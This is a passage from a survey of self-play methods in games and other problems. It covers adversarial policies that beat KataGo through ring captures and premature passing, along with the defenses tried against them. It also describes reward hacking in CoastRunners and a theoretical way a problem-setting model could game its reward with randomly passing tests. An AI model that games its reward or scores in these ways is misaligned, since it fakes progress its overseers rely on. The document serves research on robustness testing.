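In *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, Sadmine, Husna and Müller (2023) extended the test to Stockfish and to a sample of five-piece endgames. Without search, Stockfish made mistakes in 1.47% of the won positions and 1.67% of the drawn ones, compared with 1.32% and 1.07% for Leela. In the four endgames where they added a search of 400 positions, both programs made far fewer mistakes and the gap between them narrowed. They set both programs to a rating of 2850, well below Stockfish's full strength, so the comparison does not show which is better in tournament conditions.

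A program can play endgames almost perfectly and still misjudge openings. Müller's group at the University of Alberta (2024) says that in general nobody can estimate how close chess or Go programs are to perfect play, because perfect play in openings and middle games is unknown.

### Win rates in unsolved games

A tempting substitute for a solver is to let a strong program play itself and see which side wins more often. In *WallZero*, Chen, Arjonilla and colleagues (2026) did this for the two-player version of WallGo, a game from a Netflix series, using an AlphaZero-style program also called WallZero. On each turn, a player moves one of their four stones up to two steps on a 7×7 board, then builds a wall next to it. The player who encloses more territory wins.

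Chen and colleagues compared starting from an empty board, where players place all eight stones themselves, with the series' opening, where four stones are already on the board. Over 5,000 self-play games in each mode, the first player won 53.57% from the empty board and 50.37% from the series' opening, with a margin of error of 1.38 points. With a larger network, the figures were 55.95% and 51.35%. Chen and colleagues conclude that the series' opening is fairer.

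That conclusion is sound for games between copies of WallZero. But the win rates don't establish the true value of either opening, which can only be a win, a draw or a loss. In the stones game, when both players choose their moves by coin toss, the first player wins 50.5% of games from 14 stones and 50.0% from 15. With best play, the first player always wins from 14 stones and always loses from 15.

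The rise in the first player's win rate from 53.57% to 55.95% is somewhat more informative than either figure alone. If one side has a forced win, its win rate must approach 100% as both players approach perfect play, so the rise weakly suggests that the first player has a forced win from the empty board. The trend could still reverse if a stronger program found a defense that both networks miss. Both sides have the same blind spots in self-play, so more games only give a more precise estimate of the first player's win rate when that program plays itself.

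Chen and colleagues also placed the series' four stones on the board one at a time and used the network trained on the empty board to estimate the first player's win rate. The estimate generally fell, which seems to support their conclusion. But that network gives almost no probability to placing stones on those squares, so few such positions probably came up in its training. This evidence is weaker than the win rates of the network trained on that opening.

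WallZero also won all eight of its games against two professional Go players. If the games were independent, its true win rate against them is probably above 69%. The players had learned WallGo shortly before the games, so the result is weak evidence of how WallZero would do against an expert, and it doesn't measure how far WallZero is from perfect play.

A game's fairness may depend on the win rate among human players rather than on the game's true value. People still enjoy Connect Four although the first player can force a win, because few of them know how. The win rate among human players may also differ from the program's.

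To measure how close a program comes to perfect play in an unsolved game, researchers can start with positions small enough to solve. In one WallGo position, Chen and colleagues let WallZero play out two candidate moves. One led to a one-point loss and the other to a one-point win, and they present the second as the critical choice. An exact search of late positions, where walls leave the stones few moves, could confirm or refute such judgments and would provide a set of positions for measuring regret.

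## Checking a learned policy against an opponent trained to beat it

In an unsolved game, nobody can check a policy's moves against a known solution, but anyone who can run the policy can train an opponent to beat it. The tester stops training the policy, trains an attacker solely to beat it, and then plays a match between the two. The attacker approximates a best response. A true best response would do at least as well, so the match result is a lower bound on the policy's exploitability.

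Attacking a frozen policy is much easier than learning to play well in general, because the policy is part of the simulator and the attacker faces an ordinary single-player problem. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) applies the test to a program that plays the bluffing game liar's poker, and notes that a compact network is enough for the attacker. Attackers trained against an early checkpoint won about one point per round on average, and less and less against later checkpoints.

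### What the win rate means

Exploitability is the attacker's score minus the score that optimal play would concede. For example, suppose the stones policy that errs only with four stones left moves first from 100 stones. Optimal play would win every game from there, conceding a score of −1. An opponent who chooses moves by coin toss wins a quarter of the games against the policy and scores −0.5, which shows an exploitability of at least 0.5. An opponent who knows the flaw always wins and scores 1, so the true exploitability is 2. If an attacker's training stalled at the coin-tossing level, the test would find only a quarter of the policy's exploitability.

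When the value of the opening is unknown, the two programs should play each side equally often. The best average score an opponent can get against optimal play is then 0, because any advantage of playing one side is cancelled by the disadvantage of playing the other. In a game without draws, where a win scores 1 and a loss scores −1, a policy that loses to an attacker with win rate w has an average exploitability of at least 2w − 1. A win rate of 97% gives a lower bound of 0.94, out of a maximum of 1. A win rate of 50% is no evidence that the policy is exploitable, since a copy of the policy would also win half its games.

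A failed attack proves much less than a successful one. If an attacker wins none of 50 games, its true win rate is probably below 6%, but a different attacker might win every game. The failed attacker may have trained too briefly, or started too far from any winning strategy to learn from its losses.

### How researchers attacked KataGo

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, chose the Go program KataGo as their target because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. They trained their attacker much as AlphaZero trains, with three changes:

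- The attacker plays against a frozen copy of KataGo and learns only from its own turns. Learning from KataGo's turns would teach it to imitate KataGo.
- When its tree search reaches a position where KataGo is to move, it draws the move from KataGo's network. The attacker can run that network on any position but cannot see its parameters.
- Its opponents get stronger in stages. An untrained attacker would lose every game to the full program, so it first meets early KataGo checkpoints, then later ones, and then versions that search more.

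The first attacker trained with 0.13% of KataGo's compute and won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and each player then scores their stones and the empty areas that only their stones surround. The attacker secured one corner and scattered stones across the rest of the board, where KataGo was far ahead. KataGo passed as if it had already captured those stones. The attacker then passed too, and most of KataGo's territory did not count because the scattered stones were still on the board.

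Human players would normally agree to remove such hopeless stones, so this exploit is partly a technicality, although KataGo had trained under these rules. Wang and colleagues therefore added a rule that stops KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result, and the first attacker then lost all 1,000 games.

They trained a second attacker against the patched program, and it found a weakness unrelated to passing. In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, shows the attacker placing a small group that KataGo surrounds, so that KataGo's stones form a ring. The attacker then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo has many chances to save the ring but plays elsewhere, and the attacker captures all of it. For most of the game, KataGo's network estimates its winning chance at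 over 99%, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

| KataGo's search per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

KataGo had the passing rule in the first two rows but not in the last two. Without the rule, the attacker won 97.3% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at that setting. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The win rate in the last row comes from only 50 games, so the true rate is probably between 58% and 83%.

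KataGo defends better against the attacker when it searches more, but the improvement is slow because its network misevaluates positions in the search tree in the same way as the position on the board. The attacker needed only 600 visits per move, and more visits did not raise its win rate.

### A winning strategy that loses to amateurs

The attacker is a bad Go player. It loses to human amateurs, who lose to KataGo, which loses to the attacker. This rock-paper-scissors cycle includes one of the strongest programs in the world. The spinning-top picture of games suggests that such cycles become rare among strong players. Wang and colleagues' result shows that a weak policy can still beat a strong one, and a sample of policies trained to play well would probably not include that weak policy.

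Because the attacker beats KataGo but loses to amateurs, it must be exploiting a specific flaw in KataGo. The wins alone would not show this, since a stronger Go program would also beat KataGo without having found any specific flaw.

People can carry out the attack without a computer. Kellin Pelrine, a strong Go player on the research team, studied the attacker's games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. Pelrine won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat any opponent almost every time. Pelrine also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each searched 100,000 visits per move.

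Other Go programs share KataGo's weakness. Without more training, the same attacker won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, partly because the attacker's search still predicted KataGo's replies instead of its actual opponent's, but a player of its general strength should win almost none. Human players adapted better, and used the ring attack to beat both programs as well as FineArt and Sai. An attacker that can practice on a similar program therefore doesn't need access to the one it will face.

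Timbers and colleagues developed a similar method at about the same time and tested it on a private copy of AlphaZero. Wang and colleagues report that the Timbers attacker won 90% of games against AlphaZero's network without search and 65% when AlphaZero used 800 search visits per move.

### Three attempts at a defense

A natural response is to train the program against the attack. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) tested three defenses by training new attackers against each.

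KataGo's developers had already started the first defense in December 2022, when they began 0.08% of self-play games from hand-written positions with rings. They later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The original attacker won none of 50 games against the May 2023 network at 32 visits. But after Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, it won 47% of games against the same network at 4,096 visits.

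Tseng and colleagues then attacked two later networks. Against the December 2023 network, they also found a new "gift" attack, in which the attacker leads KataGo to give up two stones needlessly. KataGo would need to take one stone back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids it, so a group of the attacker's stones that had seemed lost survives. This attacker won 91% of games at 512 visits. KataGo's developers added positions from the new attacks to the training data, but Tseng and colleagues beat the resulting May 2024 network with a larger, oblong ring.

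The second defense was an arms race. In each of nine rounds, Tseng and colleagues trained the defender until it stopped improving against the latest attacker, then trained the attacker against the new defender. The defender played 18% of its training games against the attacker and the rest against itself. It learned to beat each attacker it trained against, usually in more than 95% of games at 256 visits, but the next attacker found another kind of ring, which looks only slightly different to a human.

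For the third defense, Tseng and colleagues trained a new program with a different type of network. KataGo's convolutional network combines information from neighboring points on the board, layer by layer, while the new program's vision transformer can combine information from distant points directly. They estimate that the program reaches the level of top human players at 32,768 visits, and it won two of three games against professionals. The original attacker, without any adjustment, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits, and a retrained attacker won most games even at 65,536 visits.

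| Defender | Attacker's training compute, relative to the defender's | Attacker's wins at 4,096 visits | Attacker's wins at 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 13% | 65% | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 9% | 75% | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defense | 26% | 59% | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 467% | not given | 78% |

The compute figures include the training of any earlier attacker that the new one started from. The 467% is high because of this and because the transformer's own training was short. Adapting the old attacker to the transformer took about 409 GPU-days, compared with 563 for training the transformer. On the same basis, Tseng and colleagues put the original attack at 10% of KataGo's compute, while Wang and colleagues had estimated 14%.

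The rows do not rank the defenders, since each faced a different attacker. The May 2024 network lost more often than its predecessor, but this may only mean that its attacker was better. A win rate of 42% does not by itself show any exploitability, because a copy of the defender would win 50%. At 4,096 visits, the same attacker wins 59%, which implies an exploitability of at least 0.18. How the attacker wins is stronger evidence. Tseng and colleagues report that an amateur who took over at the right moment could defend against these attacks virtually every time by capturing the small group inside the ring.

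The arms race also shows that a failed attack is weak evidence of robustness. The attackers from the fifth, sixth and eighth rounds did relatively poorly against the defenders they had trained to beat, so those defenders looked robust. But the final attacker beat all of them, even when the defenders used a lot of search.

The defenses had some effect. A fresh attacker that had never played the intermediate defenders, using only 5% of the final defender's compute, won 81% of games against it at 512 visits but just 4% at 4,096. Beating the hardened program at high search budgets took far more training than beating the original. Hardening also weakened the network. At equal search, the unhardened network from 2022 won 66% of games against the hardened one, a lead of about 115 Elo points.

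KataGo's developers have since changed the program considerably, and in 2026 they released a transformer network of their own. AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, describes the network in its announcement *Transformers are here* as significantly stronger at about the same speed, with fewer misreadings of complicated fights. That description concerns average play. There appears to be no published attack on any KataGo network newer than May 2024, so nobody has shown whether the gap has closed. The earlier transformer result is a reason not to assume that a new type of network has closed it.

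### Why the programs misjudge rings

David Wu, KataGo's main developer, initially blamed the network type together with a shortage of examples. In a comment on the online post *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, Wu suggested with more than 70% confidence that convolutional networks learn to count a group's empty neighboring points in a simple way, by passing information from stone to stone. This would give the right answer in over 99.9% of cases, so training would put little pressure on the network to learn anything better. If the group forms a ring, the information could travel all the way round, and the network could count the same points again.

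The vision transformer failed even though it does not have to pass information between neighbors, which is evidence against any explanation that depends on convolutional networks. The evidence is not conclusive, because Tseng and colleagues trained a fairly small transformer for a short time, and they acknowledge that a much deeper one might do better.

A shortage of examples explains more of the evidence. In a later comment on *Beyond the Board*, the team's summary of its work on defenses, Wu points out that rings are rare in self-play and that what the network learns about ordinary groups does not carry over to them well enough. Neither side has a reason to build a ring if neither knows that the other will mishandle it. An attacker makes these rare positions common. If 0.08% of training games contain a ring and an attacker builds one in every game, rings are 1,250 times as frequent in the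 match as in training. The attacker is deliberately making the coverage problem from the theory of average errors as bad as possible.

The gift attack fits the same explanation. Wu notes that the rule against repetition almost never affects the right move, and that the shape the attacker uses is usually harmless in real games. When Wu changed the rule, the network's predictions in these positions did not change, so the network had apparently not learned that the rule could matter there. Because the mistake is only two or three moves deep, more search corrects it more easily than it corrects the ring.

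But more examples are not enough if they are too similar. The defender in the arms race played 18% of its games against ring attacks and still lost to new variants. Wu lists many ways rings can differ, such as their size, the state of the group inside, and whether the ring is also racing to capture something outside. These combine into a huge number of situations, and each attacker tends to settle on one or two that work. Learning is also slow because it starts with positions close to the capture and spreads back to earlier ones. Writing as lightvector in *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, Wu reported in early 2023 that retraining had mostly helped in positions a few moves before the capture and that the improvement had not yet reached earlier ones.

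### Are these programs superhuman?

People who call Go programs superhuman usually mean their average strength, and the evidence for this is strong. Even without search, KataGo's network is competitive with top professionals, and Tseng and colleagues estimate that 64 visits per move are enough to surpass them. Players, including professionals, practiced with KataGo and used it for analysis for years. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody exploited these weaknesses before a trained attacker revealed them.

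Others in the dispute argue that a program cannot be superhuman if people can reliably beat it. Tseng and colleagues make this view precise by calling a system human-robust if there is no point at which an ordinarily skilled person, without hindsight, could take over and consistently get a substantially better result. Every Go program they tested fails this standard, because an amateur who took over before the capture would avoid the loss.

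Both descriptions are accurate, because average strength predicts how KataGo will do against people who play normal Go, while human robustness is about the worst that an opponent can do to it.

A match in July 2026 tested average strength. The top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo 2–1, winning the last game by 11.5 points, according to the Korean journalist 권's *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다* (2026). But Shin had a two-stone handicap, worth about 17 points, according to the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). Shin also had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not compute during Shin's turns. In the second game, Shin used a large, well-studied opening sequence to limit complications, then protected the lead and won by 4.5 points. Shin won both games by less than the handicap was worth. The result suggests that KataGo's lead over the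 best human is smaller than many people assumed, but not that the two are equal.

### The same gap in a card game

This also applies to games other than Go. Rubin (2026), in *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks in Legends of Code and Magic*, studied a competition game in which two players fight with decks of cards. The reigning champion, ByteRL, plays from its network without search. Rubin built a program that samples the opponent's hidden cards and searches over possible turns, then trained attackers against frozen versions of both programs until the attackers stopped improving.

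| Program | Win rate against ByteRL | Trained attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| ByteRL | about 50% | 90.1% |
| Search over 16 sampled sets of hidden cards | 50.5% | 61.9% |
| Search over 64 sampled sets | 56.6% | 69.3% |

The attackers' win rates against the first two programs differ by 28 points, even though the programs look equal in a direct match. The third program does best against ByteRL, but its attacker wins more often than the second program's attacker does.

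These comparisons are only approximate because the two columns come from different settings. In the matches against ByteRL, both search programs used 64 samples and differed only in how they guessed the opponent's deck. Against the attackers, they knew the deck. That knowledge makes the search stronger, so the version of the second program that Rubin attacked may have been somewhat better than ByteRL. The attack method also came from earlier work against ByteRL, and one designed for an opponent that searches might do better. Still, the 28-point gap is far larger than one would expect from the direct match.

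### Training against a population

If self-play leaves weaknesses because the learner plays only against copies of itself, a wider range of opponents should help. Fictitious self-play trains each new policy against a random choice of earlier ones. The policy-space response oracles (PSRO) method instead calculates an equilibrium mixture of the stored policies and trains a best response to it. League training adds policies whose only task is to exploit the others, so it tests policies against trained attackers throughout training.

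Ding's Princeton dissertation, *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), compared these methods on the fighting game Street Fighter II. Every method started from a policy trained against the game's built-in opponent. Ding froze the highest-rated policies from each method and trained attackers against them. The table gives results for both the left and the right player.

| Training method | Best Elo rating, left and right | Attacker's win rate, left and right |
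|---|---|---|
| Built-in opponent only | not given | 99%, 99% |
| Two learners that face only each other's latest version | 1082, 1164 | 96%, 91% |
| Fictitious self-play | 1079, 1150 | 100%, 95% |
| PSRO | 1262, 1517 | 97%, 88% |
| League training | 1682, 1503 | 94%, 94% |

Ding concludes that league training and PSRO can make policies more robust, and both did lower exploitability relative to the starting policy. But the two learners without a population lowered it by about as much. On each side, their results differ from those of league training and PSRO by no more than the margins of error, which reach five points. League training used about 14 times as many training steps as the two learners, which gave it a much higher Elo rating but hardly any more protection against a trained attacker. People could also beat the trained policies fairly consistently by defending and kicking low at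 the right moment.

This is weak evidence for population training as a remedy. It comes from one game in which every policy was still almost fully exploitable, and a larger or more varied population might do better. The arms race in Go was a small version of the same idea. Its bottleneck was finding new attacks, which took 18 times as much compute as defending against them.

### A protocol for the test

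The following procedure combines practices from these studies.

1. Freeze the whole program, including its search budget, its randomness and the rules it plays under. A different search budget makes it a different defender.
2. Set the attacker's compute limit in advance, as a share of the defender's. With unlimited compute, one could simply train a stronger player.
3. Start the attacker against an early checkpoint without search, and raise the difficulty whenever it wins often enough.
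4. Train several attackers from different starting points and with different methods. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026) trains three best responses, each by a different algorithm, and reports the result of the best one.
5. If an attack succeeds through a technicality, patch it and attack again. Wang and colleagues found the ring attack only after they had blocked the passing trick.
6. Choose the best attacker on one set of games and measure it on another. If 20 attackers all have a true win rate of 50% and play 50 games each, the best of them will typically appear to win about 63%.
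7. Play at least 1,000 final games if possible, with each side equally often. The margin of error is then about three percentage points. Repeat the match with larger search budgets for the defender.
8. Let the attacker play a weak opponent as well, and look at how it wins. If it loses to the weak opponent, it has found a specific flaw.
9. Report the attacker's win rate with its margin of error, the defender's search budget, the attacker's relative compute, what access it had to the defender, and every attack that failed. Describe the result as a lower bound. "No attacker won more than 5% of games, using up to a tenth of the defender's training compute" is a finding that others can check and try to beat, while "the program is robust" is not.

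## Using self-play outside board games

The rules of chess, shogi and Go provide an exact simulator and an exact score at the end of each game, and they let the program return easily to any earlier position. Because the players' interests are strictly opposed, the learner's opponent benefits from every weakness it finds. The opponent is also a copy of the learner, so it improves at the same rate.

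Few practical problems have all the advantages of board games, such as easy resets, a natural opponent and a clear score. Problems that exist entirely in software are easy to reset, unlike those involving a robot or a chemical plant. Most have no natural opponent, so researchers either turn them into single-player games or train one model to set problems for another. Scoring matters most, and the clearest successes come from problems where a program can check an answer exactly.

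### Multiplying matrices with fewer multiplications

The standard way to multiply two 2×2 matrices takes eight multiplications of numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. A 4×4 matrix is a 2×2 arrangement of 2×2 blocks, so using Strassen's method at both levels takes 49 multiplications instead of 64.

DeepMind's AlphaTensor looks for methods of multiplying matrices that use fewer multiplications. *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* (Fawzi, Balog and colleagues, 2022) turns this search into a single-player game. The state is a three-dimensional table of numbers that records which products of matrix entries are still unaccounted for. Each move adds one multiplication to the method and subtracts its contribution from the table. The game ends when only zeros remain. The player loses one point per move, so the method with the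 fewest multiplications scores best.

Most positions in AlphaTensor's game offer more than 10^12 moves, so its tree search considers only a sample that the network proposes. The search also rates a position by the better results it might lead to, rather than by the estimated average result as in AlphaZero, because a method for multiplying matrices has to be found only once.

If the table reaches zero, this proves that the chosen multiplications give the right answer for every pair of matrices. AlphaTensor found a method for 4×4 matrices with 47 multiplications that works in arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0. In ordinary arithmetic, it cut the number of multiplications for a 4×5 matrix times a 5×5 matrix from 80 to 76. Reaching zero does not prove that these numbers are the lowest possible. When AlphaTensor appeared, nobody knew the minimum even for 3×3 matrices.

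Later work has gone further, much of it without any learning. A flip-graph search starts with a correct method and makes random changes that keep it correct. If two of its terms share a factor a, it can use the identity

a·b·c + a·b′·c′ = a·b·(c + c′) + a·(b′ − b)·c′

When b′ equals b, the last term is zero and the method has saved a multiplication. Medley, Gokul and colleagues (2026), in *GPU-Accelerated Search for Fast Matrix Multiplication over 𝔽₂*, ran over a billion such steps per second on one graphics chip. Starting from the school method, their search reached 47 multiplications for 4×4 matrices in about 40 seconds on average. AlphaTensor had trained for a week, with 1,600 actors playing games. The comparison favors the newer search, which had a known target and handled one size at a time, while AlphaTensor learned many sizes together. But flip-graph searches also produced the modulo-2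 records for larger square matrices, with 93 multiplications for 5×5 and 245 for 7×7. Perminov (2026), in *Meta Flip Graph meets Serendipitous Product*, used them to improve results for 207 of 680 matrix formats.

For 4×4 matrices in ordinary arithmetic, AlphaTensor only matched the 49 multiplications of Strassen's algorithm. *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2025) lowered this to 48 without complex numbers. *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (2026) gives a version that needs only 204 other operations and works wherever one can divide by two.

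An exact checker helps every kind of search, so anyone planning an AlphaZero-style system for a problem that has one should first try a fast search without learning.

### Sorting three numbers

*Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023) describes AlphaDev, another DeepMind system, which writes short sorting routines. It treats programming as a game in which each move adds one processor instruction. The score combines correctness on test inputs with either the program's length or its measured running time. AlphaDev sorted three numbers with 17 instructions and five numbers with 42, while the best human benchmarks used 18 and 46. It matched the benchmark for four numbers. The LLVM project added the routines to its standard C++ library.

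Three numbers can be ordered in only 13 ways, counting ties, so testing a program on those 13 cases can prove it correct for any three numbers, provided it only compares and copies values.

DeepMind's researchers went too far when they reported a brute-force proof that no program with fewer than 17 instructions can sort three numbers. A month later, *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev* (Neri, 2023) presented a 14-instruction program that uses a loop and a 15-instruction program that has no branches. AlphaDev had worked with a subset of the processor's instructions, while Neri's 15-instruction program uses a lookup table and less common arithmetic instructions. The original proof may therefore hold for a restricted set of programs, but not for all programs the processor can run.

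Neri also wrote a plain C++ version that compiles to 18 instructions. AlphaDev's routine has 17 but took 6% to 29% longer to run, depending on the compiler and processor. Instruction count is an exact score, but it only approximates speed.

### Proving theorems in Lean

AlphaProof applies the method to mathematical proofs in Lean, a language in which a small program called the kernel checks every step. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes proving as a game. The state is the list of facts established so far and goals still to prove. A move is a tactic, a short command that advances the proof, and each move loses a point.

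Some tactics split a goal into several parts that all need proof. AlphaProof then scores the position by its longest branch. If one part takes three more steps and the other eight, the value is −8 rather than the sum, −11. This rewards splitting a problem into parts of similar difficulty.

A theorem prover needs many starting positions, whereas a board game has only one. For AlphaProof, DeepMind used a language model to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into some 80 million formal statements. Many translations were inaccurate, but this did little harm in training because AlphaProof tried to either prove or disprove each statement, and Lean could check both. Before reinforcement learning, the network trained on about 300 billion tokens (word fragments) of code and mathematics, then on 300,000 steps from human proofs. The reinforcement learning took about 80,000 TPU-days.

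For the hardest problems, AlphaProof generates variants, such as simpler or more general versions, and trains on those before trying again. The table gives its success rates on past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), excluding geometry, and on problems from the Putnam competition for undergraduates.

| Computation per problem | IMO problems solved | Putnam problems solved |
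|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes of search | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 TPU-hours of search | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 TPU-days, training on variants | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| 500 TPU-days, training on variants | 58.3% | 56.1% |

At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, each after two or three days of this extra training. Another program, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem, and together they scored 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. At the 2025 olympiad, general language models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal scores within the contest's time limit. They wrote their proofs in ordinary language, so people had to grade them.

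Lean guarantees that a proof of the formal statement is correct, but not that the statement matches the original problem, so experts translated the 2024 problems by hand. If the search fails to find a proof, the statement may still be true or false.

### When search meets an imperfect score

Suppose a million sorting routines all take exactly 100 microseconds, and each timing has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2 microseconds. If we select the routine with the fastest measurement, its measured time will typically be around 90.3 microseconds, which is about 4.9 standard deviations too low, even though the routine is no faster than the others.

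| Equally good candidates | Expected overstatement of the best, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 |

Real candidates differ in quality, so searching more still helps. If true quality and measurement error vary equally, half of the winner's apparent advantage is real. The top-scoring of 100 candidates then appears to be 3.5 standard deviations above average but is truly 1.8 above. The top-scoring of a million appears to be 6.9 above but is truly 3.4 above. The larger search finds a better candidate, but it also nearly doubles the error in the winner's score.

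Measuring the winner again removes this kind of exaggeration, because the new error is independent of the selection, but it does not correct a flaw in the score itself. Suppose one candidate in 100,000 triggers a bug that gives it the top score. A search through 100 candidates has a 0.1% chance of finding at least one such candidate. A search through a million has a 99.995% chance, and measuring that candidate again will give the same top score. A learned simulator such as MuZero's has flaws that a search can exploit in the same way.

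OpenAI documented a simple case in 2016 with the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game awards points for hitting targets along the course, and OpenAI trained a program to maximize its points, expecting it to learn to race. Instead, the program found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It crashed into other boats, caught fire and never finished the race, yet it scored about 20% more than human players on average. The simulator was exact, so the fault was in using points as a substitute for racing well.

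### Language models that set their own problems

Training a language model by self-play requires a supply of problems and a way to check the answers. In *Absolute Zero*, one model both writes and solves the problems, and a Python interpreter checks its answers.

In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), the model writes a short program and an input, and an interpreter runs the program to get the output. The model then has to work out the program, the input or the output from the other two. It gets a reward of 1 for solving a problem. For setting one, it gets 1 minus the share of attempts that succeed, or 0 if all or none do, so it gets 0.875 for a problem that one attempt in eight solves.

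Models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, already specialized in code, gained 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points, respectively. Training on these programming puzzles also raised the 7-billion-parameter model's average score in mathematics by 15.2 points. But the "zero" in the title refers only to this stage of training, since the models had already learned from a great deal of human-written text. Self-play may largely have taught them to use that knowledge better.

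Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, point out that someone who only ever used a Python interpreter could master Python without learning what real software contains. Their method, Self-play SWE-RL, therefore starts from real code repositories:

1. The model explores a repository and finds out how to run its tests.
2. It breaks the code so that some tests fail, then removes or weakens tests to hide the bug.
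3. Automatic checks confirm that the bug is real and that every changed file contributes to it.
4. The same model, now as the solver, sees the missing tests and tries to repair the code.
5. If the repair fails, the resulting code can become a new problem.

The program deletes the repository's history before the solver starts, because the solver might look up the answer there. It restores the original test files before marking the repair, in case the solver has changed them.

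The method raised a 32-billion-parameter model's success rate by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, and by 7.8 points on the harder SWE-Bench Pro. Throughout training, it did better than ordinary reinforcement learning that used human-written problem descriptions and tests. The learning signal comes from running tests on code that people wrote, so the method depends on human work even though nobody labels the problems.

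In further experiments, training the model only to repair bugs from earlier runs worked less well than training it to set and solve problems at the same time. Asking the model to remove large pieces of code gave better training problems than simply asking for bugs, which produced trivial one-line changes. Rewarding the setter for problems of suitable difficulty hardly helped compared with rewarding it for any valid bug.

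### How a problem-setter can win without teaching

That last result may be fortunate, because Wei and colleagues also show that a clever setter could earn the highest reward while the solver learns nothing. Their setter gets 1 − 1.8s if a share s of attempts succeeds, and −0.8 if all or none do. With eight attempts that each succeed with probability p, a valid bug's expected reward is

1 − 1.8 · [ p + (1 − p)^8 ]

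This is highest, at about 0.37, when p is about 0.26. A setter can reach this maximum by writing a test that passes at random 26% of the time. The solver cannot raise that pass rate, however good it becomes. Requiring the original code to pass does not prevent the trick, since the test can check for the original code and always pass it. If the setter cannot control the tests, it can hide a random failure in code too convoluted for the solver to understand.

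Learning can also stall on less contrived problems. If long multiplication is hard for the solver, the setter can keep adding digits to maintain the right difficulty and never generate any other kind of problem.

A problem-setter that exploits every implication of its rules may become better only at collecting its reward, whereas a chess player that does the same becomes better at chess. This can happen because the setter's and solver's rewards are not strictly opposed. Both lose if a problem is impossible, and the setter also loses if it is too easy. Wei and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the problems close to varied, real code and stopping self-play before the setter finds its best strategy. They present the danger as theoretical, not as something their model did.

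### Starting from random parameters

Random data cause a similar problem in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026), which trains two models that have seen no human text. One model, the generator, writes programs in a minimal programming language. Each program prints a sequence of bytes, and the other model, the learner, trains to predict the next byte. If the generator were rewarded for making sequences hard to predict, it could write programs that print random bytes.

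Cowsik and colleagues instead reward sequences that continue what the learner has been learning. They calculate how a sequence would change the learner's parameters and compare this with how the parameters have moved since the halfway point of training so far. A sequence the learner has already learned would barely change the parameters, and random bytes would push them in directions unrelated to earlier progress, so both get little reward. Because the reward is based on the learner's own progress, it is an estimate of a sequence's usefulness, with no exact check.

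With more computation, the learner improved steadily at predicting text, images, music and speech, although it had trained on none of them. It improved much more slowly when trained on randomly chosen programs. In 164 million random programs, the only recognizable mathematical sequences were arithmetic ones such as 1, 3, 5, 7, while the trained generator had found Fibonacci, geometric, quadratic and cubic sequences by round 512. Training on sequences from hand-designed grammars still worked better for text and code.

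The models had fewer than 25 million parameters, so it is unknown whether the trend continues at useful sizes. The researchers also used text and DNA data to choose training settings, so the process included a little outside information. However large the model, it cannot learn facts about the world, such as the date of an election, from any amount of self-generated data.

| System | Simulator | Score | Opponent |
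|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaTensor | Exact | Exact count of multiplications | None |
| AlphaDev | Exact | Exact test of correctness; noisy measurement of speed | None |
| AlphaProof | Exact | Exact check of the formal proof | None |
| Absolute Zero | Exact | Exact check of answers; estimated difficulty of problems | A setter with partly opposed interests |
| Self-play SWE-RL | Real code and tests | Tests, which can miss errors | A setter with partly opposed interests |
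| Zero-data pretraining | Exact | Estimated learning progress | None; the generator earns rewards for helping the learner |

### Amplification without a final score

Many questions, such as whether a piece of advice is good, have no checker. In *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, Christiano (2017) suggested that AlphaGo Zero's training loop might still be useful for such questions.

In AlphaGo Zero, as in AlphaZero, the network learns to predict the choices of a search that calls the network many times. Christiano's capability amplification replaces the tree search with some other way of using a weak policy many times. For example, a question-answering model could split a hard question into parts, answer each one, and combine the answers. Training would teach the model to give the combined answer directly. The improved model could then handle harder questions in the same way.

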